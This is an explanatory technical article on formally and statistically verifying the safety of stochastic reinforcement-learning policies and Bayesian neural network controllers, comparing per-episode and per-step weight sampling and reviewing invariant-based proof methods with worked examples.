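# Verifying Stochastic Policies and Bayesian Neural Network Controllers

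## Controllers that act at random, and what it means to verify them

A neural network controller takes in measurements such as position and speed and outputs a command, such as a steering angle, to a machine or simulated system. Some of these controllers behave at random, so the same measurements can lead to different commands. A stochastic policy computes a probability distribution over the possible actions and samples from it. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has weights that are random variables with a learned distribution. Verifying such a controller means showing, by proof or by statistics, that the system it controls stays out of dangerous states, either always or with a high enough probability. This work draws on control theory, formal methods (the mathematical study of whether programs meet their specifications) and reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error,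 guided by rewards.

Engineers often train a stochastic policy and then deploy its deterministic version, because random controllers tend to lack robustness, safety and traceability, according to *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi et al., 2024). Other controllers stay random in use. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) gives several reasons for this, including opponents who could exploit a predictable policy, symmetries that the policy has to break, and an incomplete view of the environment. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by removing noise from a random starting point in many small steps, are a more recent example. Because they are random and end-to-end, they are especially prone to erratic behaviour in unfamiliar situations, according to *From Demonstrations to Safe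 Deployment* (2025).

### The closed loop

Time runs in discrete steps, and one equation describes each step:

x' = f(x, u, v)

Here x is the current state, u is the action, v is the environmental noise (gusts of wind, uneven road, anything random that does not come from the controller), x' is the state one step later, and f is the model of the system. The controller supplies u by passing x through a series of layers to produce either an action or the parameters of a distribution over actions. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets and applies a simple nonlinear function. The loop is closed because the action changes the state that the controller reads at the next step.

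In a toy example, let x be a car's distance in metres to the right of the lane's centre, let u be the sideways movement the controller commands, and let x' = x + u + v. The car is in an unsafe state when it is 1.5 metres or more from the centre on either side.

### Three sources of randomness

The most familiar source of randomness is a sampled action. With finitely many actions, the network usually ends in a softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the car is at x = 1 and can move 0.5 to the left, stay, or move 0.5 to the right, and the network gives these actions the scores 4, 2 and 0. The probabilities are then about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The car will usually steer back towards the centre, but about once in 63 draws it will steer off the safe part of the road. With continuous actions, the network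 commonly outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian (a normal distribution). From the same position and without wind, a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would put the car in the unsafe region with a probability of about 3 in 10 million. This probability can never be zero, because a Gaussian has no outer limit.

Random weights are another source of randomness. Suppose the controller is u = −w·x, where the weight w is Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. Each draw of w gives a deterministic controller, and a draw of 0.62 gives one that steers harder than a draw of 0.45. How much the action varies depends on the state. Its standard deviation is 0.1 at x = 1 and zero at x = 0. It also matters a good deal whether the controller keeps one draw for the whole run or takes a new one at every step.

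Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network. It is usually used to prevent overfitting during training, but a designer can leave it on at run time. If two units each contribute −0.3·x to the car's command and each is independently on with probability 0.9, then both are on in 81% of forward passes, one is on in 18%, and neither is on in 1%, in which case the car does not steer. A network with n such units has 2ⁿ possible dropout masks, so 20 units give more than a million different controllers.

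### Where random weights come from

Training a BNN starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over the weights that the designer chooses before seeing any data. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the data D:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) · p(w) / p(D)

The factor p(D | w) measures how well a network with weights w explains the data, and p(D) is the average of this over the prior. The resulting weight posterior favours weights that fit the data and that the prior did not rule out. For a neural network, nobody can compute this posterior exactly, because p(D) averages over every possible weight vector and the network is nonlinear in its weights.

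Practitioners therefore approximate the posterior. Variational inference searches a simple family of distributions, usually independent Gaussians, for the one closest to the posterior under a chosen measure of divergence. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a chain of weight vectors whose long-run distribution is the posterior. It assumes nothing about the posterior's shape, but it is exact only in the limit of an infinitely long chain. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on after training and treats the random masks as draws from an approximate posterior, so sampling takes little compute. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) used each of the three methods to train a camera-based steering controller in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*.

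Any probability over the weights is thus a probability under the approximation. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) state in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* that their bounds hold only for the network they trained, since another inference method would have produced a different distribution and therefore different bounds.

A BNN need not act at random, either. Michelmore and colleagues give the example of a car that meets an obstacle in the middle of the road, where the network gives swerving left and swerving right equal probability. Choosing the action that minimises squared error averages the two and steers the car straight at the obstacle. In their experiments the car took the most likely steering class, which makes the deployed controller a deterministic function of the image even though its weights are random. Wicker and colleagues instead use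 the BNN as the learned model of the system, the f of the equation above, and steer the system with a deterministic policy. The meaning of any probability in this field therefore depends on which part of the loop is random.

### Safety, horizons and reach-avoid probability

A run is a sequence of states that starts in a given set of initial states and follows the loop. It is safe if it never enters the unsafe set. A finite-horizon claim covers only the first N steps, whereas an infinite-horizon claim covers every step. Sure safety means that every run is safe, whatever the random draws. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) allows a run to contain any action to which the policy gives weight, so an action that leads to the unsafe set breaks sure safety even if the policy picks it only once in a million draws.

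The alternative is to ask how probable an unsafe run is. For a stochastic policy with finitely many actions and no other randomness, Bacci and Parker write the probability of failure within k steps as a recursion. It is 1 if the state is already unsafe, and 0 if the state is safe and no steps remain. Otherwise it is the average, over the possible next states, of the probability of failure within k − 1 steps. The toy car at x = 1, with its three scores and no wind, fails on the first step with probability 0.0159. With probability 0.1173 it stays where it is and faces the same risk on the second step, and with probability 0.8668 it moves to x = 0.5, from which one more step cannot take it off the safe part of the road. Its probability of failure within two steps is therefore 0.0159 + 0.1173 × 0.0159, or about 0.018.

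A probability of failure means little without the number of steps it covers. A loop that fails with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of earlier steps, fails within 1,000 steps with a probability of about 0.63, and over an infinite horizon it is certain to fail.

Safety alone also rewards a controller for doing nothing. The reach-avoid probability adds a task. Wicker and colleagues take a goal set G and a safe set S that do not overlap, and ask for

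Pr[ xₖ is in G for some k ≤ N, and xⱼ is in S for every j < k ]

The reach-avoid probability is the probability that a run reaches the goal within N steps without first leaving the safe set. A car that stays stopped in the middle of its lane never leaves the safe set, but its reach-avoid probability is zero for any goal further down the road.

### Why tools for fixed networks do not carry over

For a deterministic controller π in a system without noise, the loop reduces to a single function, x' = f(x, π(x)) = g(x). *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies a modern verifier to this setting. Given a box of states B and a condition F(x) > 0, the software constructs a linear function that lies below F everywhere in the box and checks whether its minimum over the box is positive. If the check is inconclusive, the software splits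 the box and checks the pieces, tens of thousands at a time on a graphics processor. The same method bounds where g can send a box of states in one step. Reachability analysis repeats this calculation and checks that the resulting tube of states never meets the failure set. The hard part, according to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), is propagating a set of states through the network's nonlinearities.

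Even here, verifying the loop takes more than verifying the network. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise checks, which test whether the policy picks a bad action somewhere in a region, from multi-step checks, which follow the loop through time. A policy can pass the check at every step and still reach an unsafe state as small errors accumulate. All but one of the formal tools in the survey's comparison are step-wise.

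When the controller is random, a state has many successors instead of one. Three actions per step give about 3.5 billion possible action sequences over 20 steps, and Gaussian actions or weights give a continuum of successors after a single step. The verifier can no longer bound the output of a single function g. Randomness also complicates the usual proof techniques. To prove that a deterministic loop is stable, one looks for a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step, so that V(g(x)) < V(x). With a random controller, V at the next state is random, so the condition is ambiguous until one specifies whether V must decrease for every possible draw or only on average.

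If the condition must hold for every draw, the random quantity becomes one more unknown input. For a BNN, the verifier must then prove the condition for every combination of a state in a box and weights in a set. In the formalism of Li and colleagues, a network's weights are fixed constants, so a layer is a linear function of its input. When the weights also vary, each layer multiplies one unknown by another. Zeng, Yang and colleagues conclude in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers* that results for deterministic controllers do not transfer straightforwardly, because verifying a BNN involves at least verifying every deterministic network that could be drawn from it.

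Averaging has its own difficulty, because the verifier now needs the probabilities as well as the set of possible outcomes. Checking a deterministic policy that always takes the highest-scoring action requires only the ranking of the scores, so the softmax can be ignored. For a policy that samples, the verifier needs the softmax values themselves, but many exact verifiers rely on piecewise linearity, which the softmax lacks. For random weights, the average is an integral over the posterior that has no closed form. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), the extended version of Wicker and colleagues' work, still describes its control benchmarks as hard to certify because they combine nonlinearity, randomness and dependence between steps.

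Slides by Lechner (2022) show how much of this had been solved by then. They divide the problem into four cases by whether the policy and the system are deterministic or random. Lechner marked the case where both are deterministic as "solved" (the quotation marks are his), through Lyapunov and barrier functions. His own papers covered the two cases where only one is random, and he listed the case where both are random as "future work".

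### What a verifier can claim

Verification in the strict sense proves that a system meets its specification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from weaker forms of validation such as falsification, which searches for a run that breaks the specification and offers no assurance if it finds none. Researchers make four kinds of claims about controllers that act at random, and only two of them are proofs.

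Lechner and colleagues can prove for a BNN policy that no run over an infinite horizon is unsafe if the weights stay in a safe set W. The deployed controller has to reject any draw outside W. The guarantee is not probabilistic, but it depends on this rejection step and covers only the controller's randomness, because their system has no noise term. Such guarantees are most clearly appealing when many copies of a system run for a long time. Lechner and colleagues point out that a 99.9% guarantee for one autonomous vehicle is too weak for a fleet of millions, and Zeng and colleagues cite a requirement for a failure probability on the order of 10⁻⁸ over a planning horizon.

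A certified bound is a guarantee such as "the failure probability is at most p." Bacci and Parker compute such a bound over a finite horizon. It holds from every initial state, and the only randomness is in the policy's choice of actions. Wicker and colleagues compute a guaranteed lower bound on the reach-avoid probability, where the randomness comes from the weights of the learned system model and from Gaussian noise. A certified bound can overstate the risk by a wide margin. If the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.3, the controller may fail in 30% of runs or in almost none.

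Michelmore and colleagues estimated the probability that their car stays safe within the horizon by running it many times in a driving simulator and counting the safe runs. They used a concentration inequality, a theorem on how far an average of samples can stray from the true mean, to give the estimate a stated error and confidence level. The confidence level is separate from the probability of safety. It accounts for the chance that an unlucky sample put the estimate further from the truth than the stated error. The sources of randomness covered by the probability of safety depend on what the experimenter samples. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), each scenario pairs a random starting state with a random sequence of disturbances, so the guarantee averages over starting states, whereas Bacci and Parker's bound holds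 for the worst starting state. Simulated runs also come to an end, which is why Lechner and colleagues consider sampling unsuitable for infinite horizons.

The claim that a random controller does better than a fixed one rests on a comparison, often between a stochastic policy and its own deterministic version. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports training Gaussian policies on a simulated swimmer at five levels of variance between 0.01 and 1, switching off the randomness, and measuring the change in performance and energy cost over five runs. Such a comparison ranks two controllers but doesn't show whether either is safe enough to use. Certified upper bounds on failure probability aren't enough to rank them, since a controller with a bound of 0.05 may be safer than one with a bound of 0.02 if its bound is much looser.

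## When the weights are drawn: once per run or at every step

A Bayesian neural network specifies a distribution over weights but not when the controller samples from it. The controller can sample one weight vector at the start and keep it for the whole run (a per-episode draw), or sample a new one at every time step (a per-step redraw). The same posterior gives a different random process in each case, so the claim "this controller is safe with probability 0.99" is ambiguous unless one specifies the process. The same ambiguity arises with dropout masks, but rarely with policies that sample their actions, since these normally draw a new sample at every step.

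### Two processes from one posterior

Let q(w) be the approximate posterior, let π_w be the deterministic controller with weights w, and let S be the set of safe states. With a per-episode draw, the loop samples w once and then follows

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, π_w(xₖ), vₖ)

with the same w at every step. The probability of staying safe for N steps is

∫ Pr[ x₁, …, x_N all in S | w ] q(w) dw

Inside the integral is the safety probability of one fixed controller, and the integral averages it over the posterior.

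With a per-step redraw, the loop samples a new wₖ from q at each step, independently of the earlier ones. The average over weights now sits inside each step, where it gives the probability that the next state lies in a set A:

T(A | x) = ∫ Pr[ f(x, π_w(x), v) in A ] q(w) dw

Applying T repeatedly then gives the probability of staying safe for N steps, through the same kind of recursion that Bacci and Parker use for sampled actions.

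When the loop redraws its weights at every step, the state alone is a Markov process, meaning that once the current state is known, earlier states don't help predict the next one. This fails when the weights are drawn once per run, because earlier states then carry information about the weights. For example, suppose the loop is x' = c·x, where c is a single random weight, and the state moves from 1 to 0.5. If c is drawn once, it must be 0.5, so the next state is certainly 0.25. If c is redrawn at every step, the move from 1 to 0.5 doesn't help predict the next value of c. Recovering the Markov property for a single draw requires tracking the pair (x, w), where the weights w stay constant throughout the run.

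For a single step the two regimes agree exactly. From the second step on they can differ in either direction.

### Two examples with opposite results

The loop x' = c·x starts at x = 1, and a state is unsafe if |x| is 2 or more. The coefficient c is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.8.

With one draw per run, the state after k steps is cᵏ. If |c| ≤ 1, the state never grows in magnitude, and if |c| > 1, it eventually passes 2. The run is therefore safe forever exactly when |c| ≤ 1, which has probability 0.789.

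When the weights are redrawn at every step, the state after k steps is a product of k independent factors. The mean of |c|³ is 0.8³ × 1.596, or about 0.817, so the expected value of |x|³ is multiplied by 0.817 at every step. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale (a quantity that does not grow on average) that starts at 1 ever reaches 8 with probability at most 1/8. Since |x| reaches 2 when |x|³ reaches 8, the redrawn loop is safe forever with probability at least 0.875. Redrawing helps here because a large factor is usually followed by small ones over the next few steps, whereas a single bad draw multiplies the state by the same large factor every time.

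Suppose instead that 1% of the posterior consists of weights that produce an immediately unsafe action in every state, and that the other 99% are harmless. A controller that draws its weights once stays safe forever with probability 0.99. A controller that redraws at every step must avoid the bad 1% each time, so it stays safe for 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366.

| Steps | Growth example, one draw | Growth example, redraws | 1% example, one draw | 1% example, redraws |
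|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.820 | at least 0.875 | 0.990 | 0.904 |
| 100 | 0.792 | at least 0.875 | 0.990 | 0.366 |
| No limit | 0.789 | at least 0.875 | 0.990 | 0 |

A safety probability for one regime is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound for the other. As a rule of thumb, drawing the weights once per run is more dangerous when harm comes from a small error that persists, while redrawing them at every step is more dangerous when harm comes from a rare error with immediate effect. A real network can have some weight vectors that produce the first kind of error and others that produce the second.

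### What happens over an infinite horizon

The zero in the last row of the table is an instance of a general result. Suppose that, for some number of steps m and some probability p > 0, the redrawn loop has, from every safe state, probability at least p of leaving the safe set within m steps. Then the loop eventually fails with probability 1.

To prove this, we divide the run into blocks of m steps. The loop survives the first block with probability at most 1 − p. If it does, it is in a safe state and its next weights are independent of those already drawn. The assumption applies again from that state, so the loop survives the second block with probability at most 1 − p. The probability of surviving j blocks is at most (1 − p)ʲ, which tends to zero as j grows. In the 1% example, m is 1 and p is 0.01, and the probability of surviving 1,000 steps is about 0.00004.

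The second step of the proof fails when the weights are drawn only once, because surviving a step is evidence about which weights were drawn. In the 1% example, a run that survives its first step must have drawn harmless weights, so its risk from then on is zero. Without environmental noise, the probability that a single draw is safe forever is the posterior probability of the set of weights whose run from the starting state never leaves S.

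This sharpens the remark by Lechner and colleagues that BNNs are usually unsafe by default. Gaussian weights, like Gaussian actions, typically give unsafe actions a small probability. If that probability stays above a fixed positive number throughout the safe set, a controller that redraws its weights at every step is certain to fail eventually, but one that keeps its first draw may still run safely forever with probability close to 1.

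The argument doesn't apply to the growth example because no single p works for every safe state. From x = 1, leaving the safe set in one step takes a draw 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. From x = 0.1 it takes a draw 25 standard deviations out, and from x = 0 the state cannot leave at all. For any fixed m, the chance of leaving within m steps shrinks towards zero as x does. When the weights are redrawn at every step, the state also tends to shrink. The average of ln|c| is about −0.86, so a typical run multiplies the state's size by about 0.42 per step. Most runs get close to zero, where failure is next to impossible, before a sequence of large factors occurs.

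Environmental noise can remove the chance that a run with fixed weights stays safe forever. Suppose the loop is x' = c·x + v, where v is Gaussian wind. For any c, the state leaves the safe set in one step with at least the probability that |v| is 2 or more. The block argument then applies to each fixed c, so both regimes fail with probability 1 over an infinite horizon and can differ only in their finite-horizon probabilities.

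### Proofs that hold for both

A sure-safety proof can avoid the choice between the regimes if it covers every possible sequence of weights. Take a set W of weight vectors and a set Inv of states that contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones. Suppose that

f(x, π_w(x)) is in Inv for every x in Inv and every w in W

If the current state is in Inv and the current weights are in W, the next state is also in Inv. By induction, a run that starts in Inv stays there as long as the weights are in W at every step. This holds however the weights at one step relate to those at the next, so they can be fixed for the whole run, drawn independently at each step, or chosen by an adversary to do as much harm as possible.

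This is the condition in Lechner and colleagues' definition of a positive invariant. Their system samples an action from the policy's distribution at every time step, which for a BNN means sampling weights at every time step. Their safety claim also covers a run that uses the same weight vector from W at every step.

How often the controller must check that its weights lie in W does depend on the regime. A controller that draws its weights once per run checks them once, while one that redraws at every step must check at every step. Suppose W holds 95% of the posterior probability and the engineer leaves out the check. A single draw still gives a run that is safe forever with probability at least 0.95. Over 100 steps with a redraw at each, the proof guarantees safety with probability only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006.

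Requiring safety under arbitrary switching can also rule out a controller that is safe when its weights are drawn once, because weight vectors that are each safe on their own can be unsafe in alternation. Suppose the state is a pair (a, b) that starts at (1, 0) and is unsafe if either number reaches 3. One weight vector produces the loop (a, b) → (2b, 0) and another produces (a, b) → (0, 2a). A run that keeps the first goes to (0, 0) and stays there, and a run that keeps the second goes to (0, 2) and then to (0, 0), so both are safe forever. A run that uses the second and then the first goes from (1, 0) to (0, 2) to (4, 0), which is unsafe. If the posterior gives each vector probability one half, a run is safe with probability 1 when the weights are drawn once and 0.75 when they are redrawn at every step.

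Each of these two weight vectors has its own invariant set, but no single set is invariant under both. Separate invariants would be enough for a controller that draws its weights once per episode. Lechner and colleagues search for a single invariant that works for all of W, so if the search fails, W may still be safe under a per-episode draw.

Zeng and colleagues work in continuous time, so there are no steps at which to redraw the weights. They let the weights be a function of time, w(t), which must stay inside W and be locally Lipschitz (its rate of change is bounded over any short period). A constant function satisfies this, so their definition includes drawing the weights once per episode. It excludes a digital controller that redraws its weights every 10 milliseconds, because those weights jump. Their safe weight sets also consist of disjoint boxes, so w(t), which cannot jump, must stay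 in one box.

The proof still extends to such a controller. Zeng and colleagues require their barrier certificate B to be increasing at every state where B is zero, for every control value within a distance γ of a reference controller. All weights in W produce control values in that range. The run cannot cross the barrier between jumps, while the weights are constant, and the new control value at each jump satisfies the same condition.

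### When the random network is the model of the system

Wicker and colleagues use the BNN to model the system, not to control it. Their one-step transition probability integrates over the posterior at every step, which corresponds to redrawing the weights each time. The extended version, *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, states explicitly that the weights are resampled at each time step and not fixed along a trajectory.

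Drawing new weights at every step makes the computation feasible, because the method works backwards from the goal and needs only one value for each region of the state space. If the weights stayed fixed, it would need a value for each combination of a state region and a weight region. A small network with 4 inputs, 16 hidden units and 1 output has 97 weights and offsets, and cutting the range of each into ten pieces would give 10⁹⁷ weight regions. The per-episode probability requires a different approach, such as bounding the reach-avoid probability for whole boxes of weights and summing the bounds, each multiplied by the posterior probability of its box.

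It is less clear that redrawing describes the uncertainty in a learned model. Suppose the car from the toy example drifts sideways by b metres per step because of poor wheel alignment, and the policy does not correct for it. After training, the posterior for b is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The real drift is a fixed number that the data did not determine exactly, and it does not change between steps. If the car starts in the centre of the lane, it is 25·|b| metres from the centre after 25 steps. It has then reached the unsafe region at 1.5 metres if |b| is at least 0.06, which has probability 0.549.

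If the model redraws b at every step, drifts to the left and to the right mostly cancel. The position after 25 steps has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres instead of 2.5. The probability that the car is ever unsafe during those steps is at most about 0.005, which is twice the probability that it is unsafe at the end. A verifier could therefore correctly certify 99% safety for the redrawn model, even though the car has a 45% probability of staying safe if the drift is unknown but constant.

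*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes both options for an ensemble, a collection of networks that each trained on a different resample of the data. The ensemble plays the role of the posterior, and five networks were enough in their experiments. Their planner simulates many particles, each of which is one possible run. In the variant they call TS1, each particle picks a network at random at every step, while in TS∞ it keeps one network for the whole trial. They argue that TS∞ fits the assumption that the true system does not change over time. It also separates uncertainty due to lack of data, seen as disagreement between networks, from randomness in the system itself. They describe TS1 as a soft restriction on how far the simulated runs can split into distinct groups, because differences between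 networks cannot compound.

The size of that restriction depends on the failure. Suppose one of the five networks predicts a crash, but only after a particle has followed it for ten steps in a row. Over a ten-step plan, 20% of TS∞ particles crash, compared with about one in ten million TS1 particles. If that network instead predicts a crash in a single step from any state, 20% of TS∞ particles still crash, but 89% of TS1 particles do too.

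*Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* describes redrawing as common in the literature and cites *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2016), which is a mixed precedent. Depeweg and colleagues first write the expected cost of a policy with the integral over the weights inside the product over time steps, which amounts to redrawing. They then equate this to an expression that integrates over the weights once for the whole run. The two expressions generally differ, for the same reason that the two regimes do. The paper's algorithm follows the second expression. It samples a set of weight vectors, keeps each one for a complete simulated run, and redraws only the disturbance and the additive noise at each step. This treats the weights as unknown but constant and the disturbances,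 such as gusts of wind, as changing.

### Experiments with fixed and resampled draws

In *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen tried to add a fixed draw to PILCO, an algorithm that learns a model of the system as a Gaussian process (a distribution over functions) and improves a policy by simulating it on that model. PILCO ignores the correlation over time that arises when the model is wrong in the same way at every step, and according to Gal and colleagues it therefore underestimates the uncertainty about future states. Their version, Deep PILCO, uses a network with dropout as the model, samples one dropout mask per particle and keeps that mask for the whole simulated run.

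In the cart-pole swing-up task, a controller moves a cart so that a hanging pendulum swings up and balances. Deep PILCO matched PILCO's cost on this task within 26 trials and then reached a cost of 0.3, against 0.4 for PILCO, averaged over four random runs. The comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping the mask, because the two methods also differ in the type of model and in how they propagate uncertainty. Deep PILCO also trained for 100 iterations, while PILCO trained for 40 because of its computing time.

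Deep PILCO's resampling of particles makes the result even harder to attribute to the fixed draw. After each simulated step, the algorithm fits a Gaussian to the mean and standard deviation of all the particles and replaces them with new samples from it. Gal and colleagues found this step crucial for learning, partly because it penalises policies under which the simulated runs split into separate groups. But it also breaks the link between a particle's position and its mask, so most of the correlation that the fixed masks were supposed to preserve is lost. In the drifting-car example, a particle with a drift of 0.1 metres per step should be a metre off after ten steps, but the resampling puts it at a random position each time. With many particles, the variance then grows by 0.01 per step, as it does when the model redraws the drift. With a batch of ten particles, the size Gal and colleagues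 used to optimise their controller, the average drift of the ten persists, but its standard deviation is only about 0.03 metres per step.

Chua and colleagues noted in 2018 that little earlier work had compared such propagation methods experimentally. Both regimes remain in use. In *HopCast* (2025), the trajectory-sampling procedure assigns each particle to one ensemble member for all time steps and redraws only the noise that this member predicts. *Dropout MPC* (2024) draws new dropout masks at every control step. It is a form of model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly plans several steps ahead with a model, applies the first action and plans again. Each time, the controller first plans with the full network, then uses the models produced by several masks to choose a control input by voting.

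A verifier for this last design would have to treat the masks as redrawn at every step, since the controller discards them after each action. The 1% example does not carry over directly, because a single mask with an unsafe plan may not change the vote. The relevant probability at each step is that of the voted input being unsafe.

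## Proving safety for every weight in a set

Only two published methods appear to prove sure safety over an infinite horizon for a BNN controller. Lechner and colleagues published one for discrete-time systems in 2021, and Zeng and colleagues published one for continuous-time systems in 2023. Both methods start from a trained BNN and compute a safe weight set W, and the controller must then reject any sampled weights outside W. They differ in the shape of W and in the certificate that proves safety for every weight in it.

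### A box around the posterior means

Lechner and colleagues take W to be a box. If μᵢ is the posterior mean of weight i, the box of radius ε is

W_ε = { w : |wᵢ − μᵢ| ≤ ε for every i }

where w includes the network's offsets as well as its weights. An infinite ε gives back the unrestricted BNN. The larger the ε that a proof can cover, the more of its original randomness the controller keeps.

Suppose that the toy car starts within 1 metre of the centre, that there is no wind, and that the controller is u = −w·x, where w has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. Each step then turns x into (1 − w)·x. If w lies between 0 and 2, no step moves the car further from the centre, so the interval from −1 to 1 is a positive invariant. A safe box centred on 0.5 can therefore have a radius of up to 0.5, or five standard deviations. A larger box contains negative weights, which steer the car away from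 the centre, and if the controller keeps drawing them, the car ends up in the unsafe region. Weights between 1 and 2 are also safe, but a box centred on 0.5 cannot include them without including negative ones. Lechner and colleagues concede that the box is a somewhat restrictive shape and suggest more general shapes as future work.

### Removing the weights from the problem

For a real network, a solver has to decide whether some state in a proposed invariant and some weights in the box lead to a next state outside the invariant. This problem contains products of unknown weights and unknown neuron values. Lechner and colleagues avoid these products by removing the weights from the problem.

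Their networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output of a hidden unit is therefore never negative, and raising a weight on it can only raise the input of the next unit. Let y be the outputs of one hidden layer and z the inputs to the next. Over all weights in the box, z satisfies

(M − ε)·y + (m − ε) ≤ z ≤ (M + ε)·y + (m + ε)

Here M and m hold the mean weights and mean offsets, and ε is added to or subtracted from every entry. All three are known, so the constraints are linear in the unknowns y and z. For example, suppose a unit receives the values 3 and 1 through weights with means 1 and −2, its offset has mean 0, and ε is 0.1. The weighted sum plus the offset then lies between 0.9·3 − 2.1·1 − 0.1 = 0.5 and 1.1·3 − 1.9·1 + 0.1 = 1.5.

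The input layer needs different treatment, because a state variable can be negative. If the state is −3 and the weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the product lies between −3.3 and −2.7. The hidden-layer formula would demand a number that is at least −2.7 and at most −3.3. No such number exists, so the solver would find no counterexample and wrongly report that the box is safe. Lechner and colleagues therefore split each input x into a positive part x⁺ = max(0, x) and a negative part x⁻ = min(0, x), and swap the extreme weights for the negative part:

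(M − ε)·x⁺ + (M + ε)·x⁻ + (m − ε) ≤ z ≤ (M + ε)·x⁺ + (M − ε)·x⁻ + (m + ε)

They prove that this encoding is exact, meaning the constraints have a solution if and only if some network in the box produces the forbidden output. The neuron values of any such network satisfy the constraints, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose the constraints have a solution. As a unit's incoming weights move from the corner of the box that gives the lowest input to the corner that gives the highest, the unit's input changes continuously, so it must pass through the value in the solution. Each weight feeds only one unit, so the weights for different units can be chosen separately. Verifying the whole box therefore adds no approximation error to the check of a single step.

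The ReLU units are the only remaining nonlinearity in the policy. A mixed-integer linear programme gives each unit a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on, and the solver searches over the combinations. This encoding requires bounded inputs and a finite ε. Lechner and colleagues note that solvers in the Reluplex family can handle the unbounded cases and that nonlinear arithmetic solvers such as dReal can handle nonlinear systems, but both scale less well.

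### Learning the invariant

A second neural network g, with fixed weights, defines the candidate invariant Inv as the set of states where g(x) ≥ 0. Inv must contain every starting state and no unsafe state, and no step with weights from W_ε may lead out of it. These are the conditions of the earlier induction argument, so an Inv that meets them proves safety for all time.

Lechner and colleagues find g by alternating between training and checking. The first training data are sampled starting states, labeled "inside", and sampled unsafe states, labeled "outside". In an optional step they call bootstrapping, they also simulate runs from random points across the state space and label each point by whether its run became unsafe.

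The solver searches for a state x in Inv and weights in the box whose next state x' lies outside Inv. It maximises g(x) − g(x') to find the worst such violation. Any pair it finds is added to the training data, with a loss term that is positive only while g places x inside and x' outside. The term is the product of two classification errors, so training can remove the violation by moving either x out of Inv or x' into it. The solver also searches for starting states outside Inv and unsafe states inside it, and adds each one as a labelled example. If all three searches prove that no violation exists, Inv is a valid invariant.

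The proof depends only on these last three searches. Wrong labels from the simulations, or a poorly trained g, can waste time but can't produce a false proof. If the algorithm runs out of time, it returns "unsafe", which means only that it found no invariant. Lechner and colleagues show that a valid invariant has the lowest possible training loss under one choice of loss function. They don't show that training will find it, and they leave to future work the problem of proving that a weight set is unsafe.

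To find a large box, they begin with a small ε and increase it until the proof fails or time runs out. Each round starts with the invariant network and the labelled examples from the last successful round, but the solver must repeat the proof from the beginning. Zeng and colleagues object that results for a small box cannot be reused for a larger one, which is true only of the proof.

### What the method verified

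Lechner and colleagues tested the method on three small control tasks:

- The unstable linear system has two state variables, and the controller must keep both below 1.2 in absolute value after starting within 0.6.
- The inverted pendulum starts within 30 degrees of upright, and the controller must keep it from falling. Lechner and colleagues replaced its sine term with straight-line segments so that their mixed-integer solver could handle it.
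- In collision avoidance, an intruder moves one unit closer at each step, and the controller must move up or down to avoid it. This system does not settle at a fixed target, so a proof of stability would not suit it.

Every policy network had one hidden layer of 16 units. Two BNNs were trained for each task, one with random weights from the second layer on and one with random weights in all layers. The table gives the largest verified radius, in standard deviations σ of the weights, and the runtime in seconds.

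| Task | Random weights | No retraining | Retraining | Retraining and bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | second layer on | none (3 s) | 1.5σ (569 s) | 2σ (760 s) |
| Linear system | all layers | 0.2σ (3 s) | 0.5σ (6 s) | 0.5σ (96 s) |
| Pendulum | second layer on | none (2 s) | 2σ (220 s) | 2σ (40 s) |
| Pendulum | all layers | none (2 s) | 0.2σ (1,729 s) | 1.5σ (877 s) |
| Collision avoidance | second layer on | none (2 s) | none | 2σ (154 s) |
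| Collision avoidance | all layers | none (2 s) | none | 1.5σ (225 s) |

Without retraining on counterexamples, the method found a proof for only one of the six networks, at 0.2σ. With retraining, it found proofs for four, with radii from 0.2σ to 2σ, and adding bootstrapping gave proofs for all six. On the pendulum with random weights in all layers, bootstrapping enlarged the box from 0.2σ to 1.5σ and roughly halved the runtime. On the linear system, bootstrapping enlarged one network's box from 1.5σ to 2σ but took 191 seconds longer. For the other network, it took 90 seconds longer and left the box at 0.5σ.

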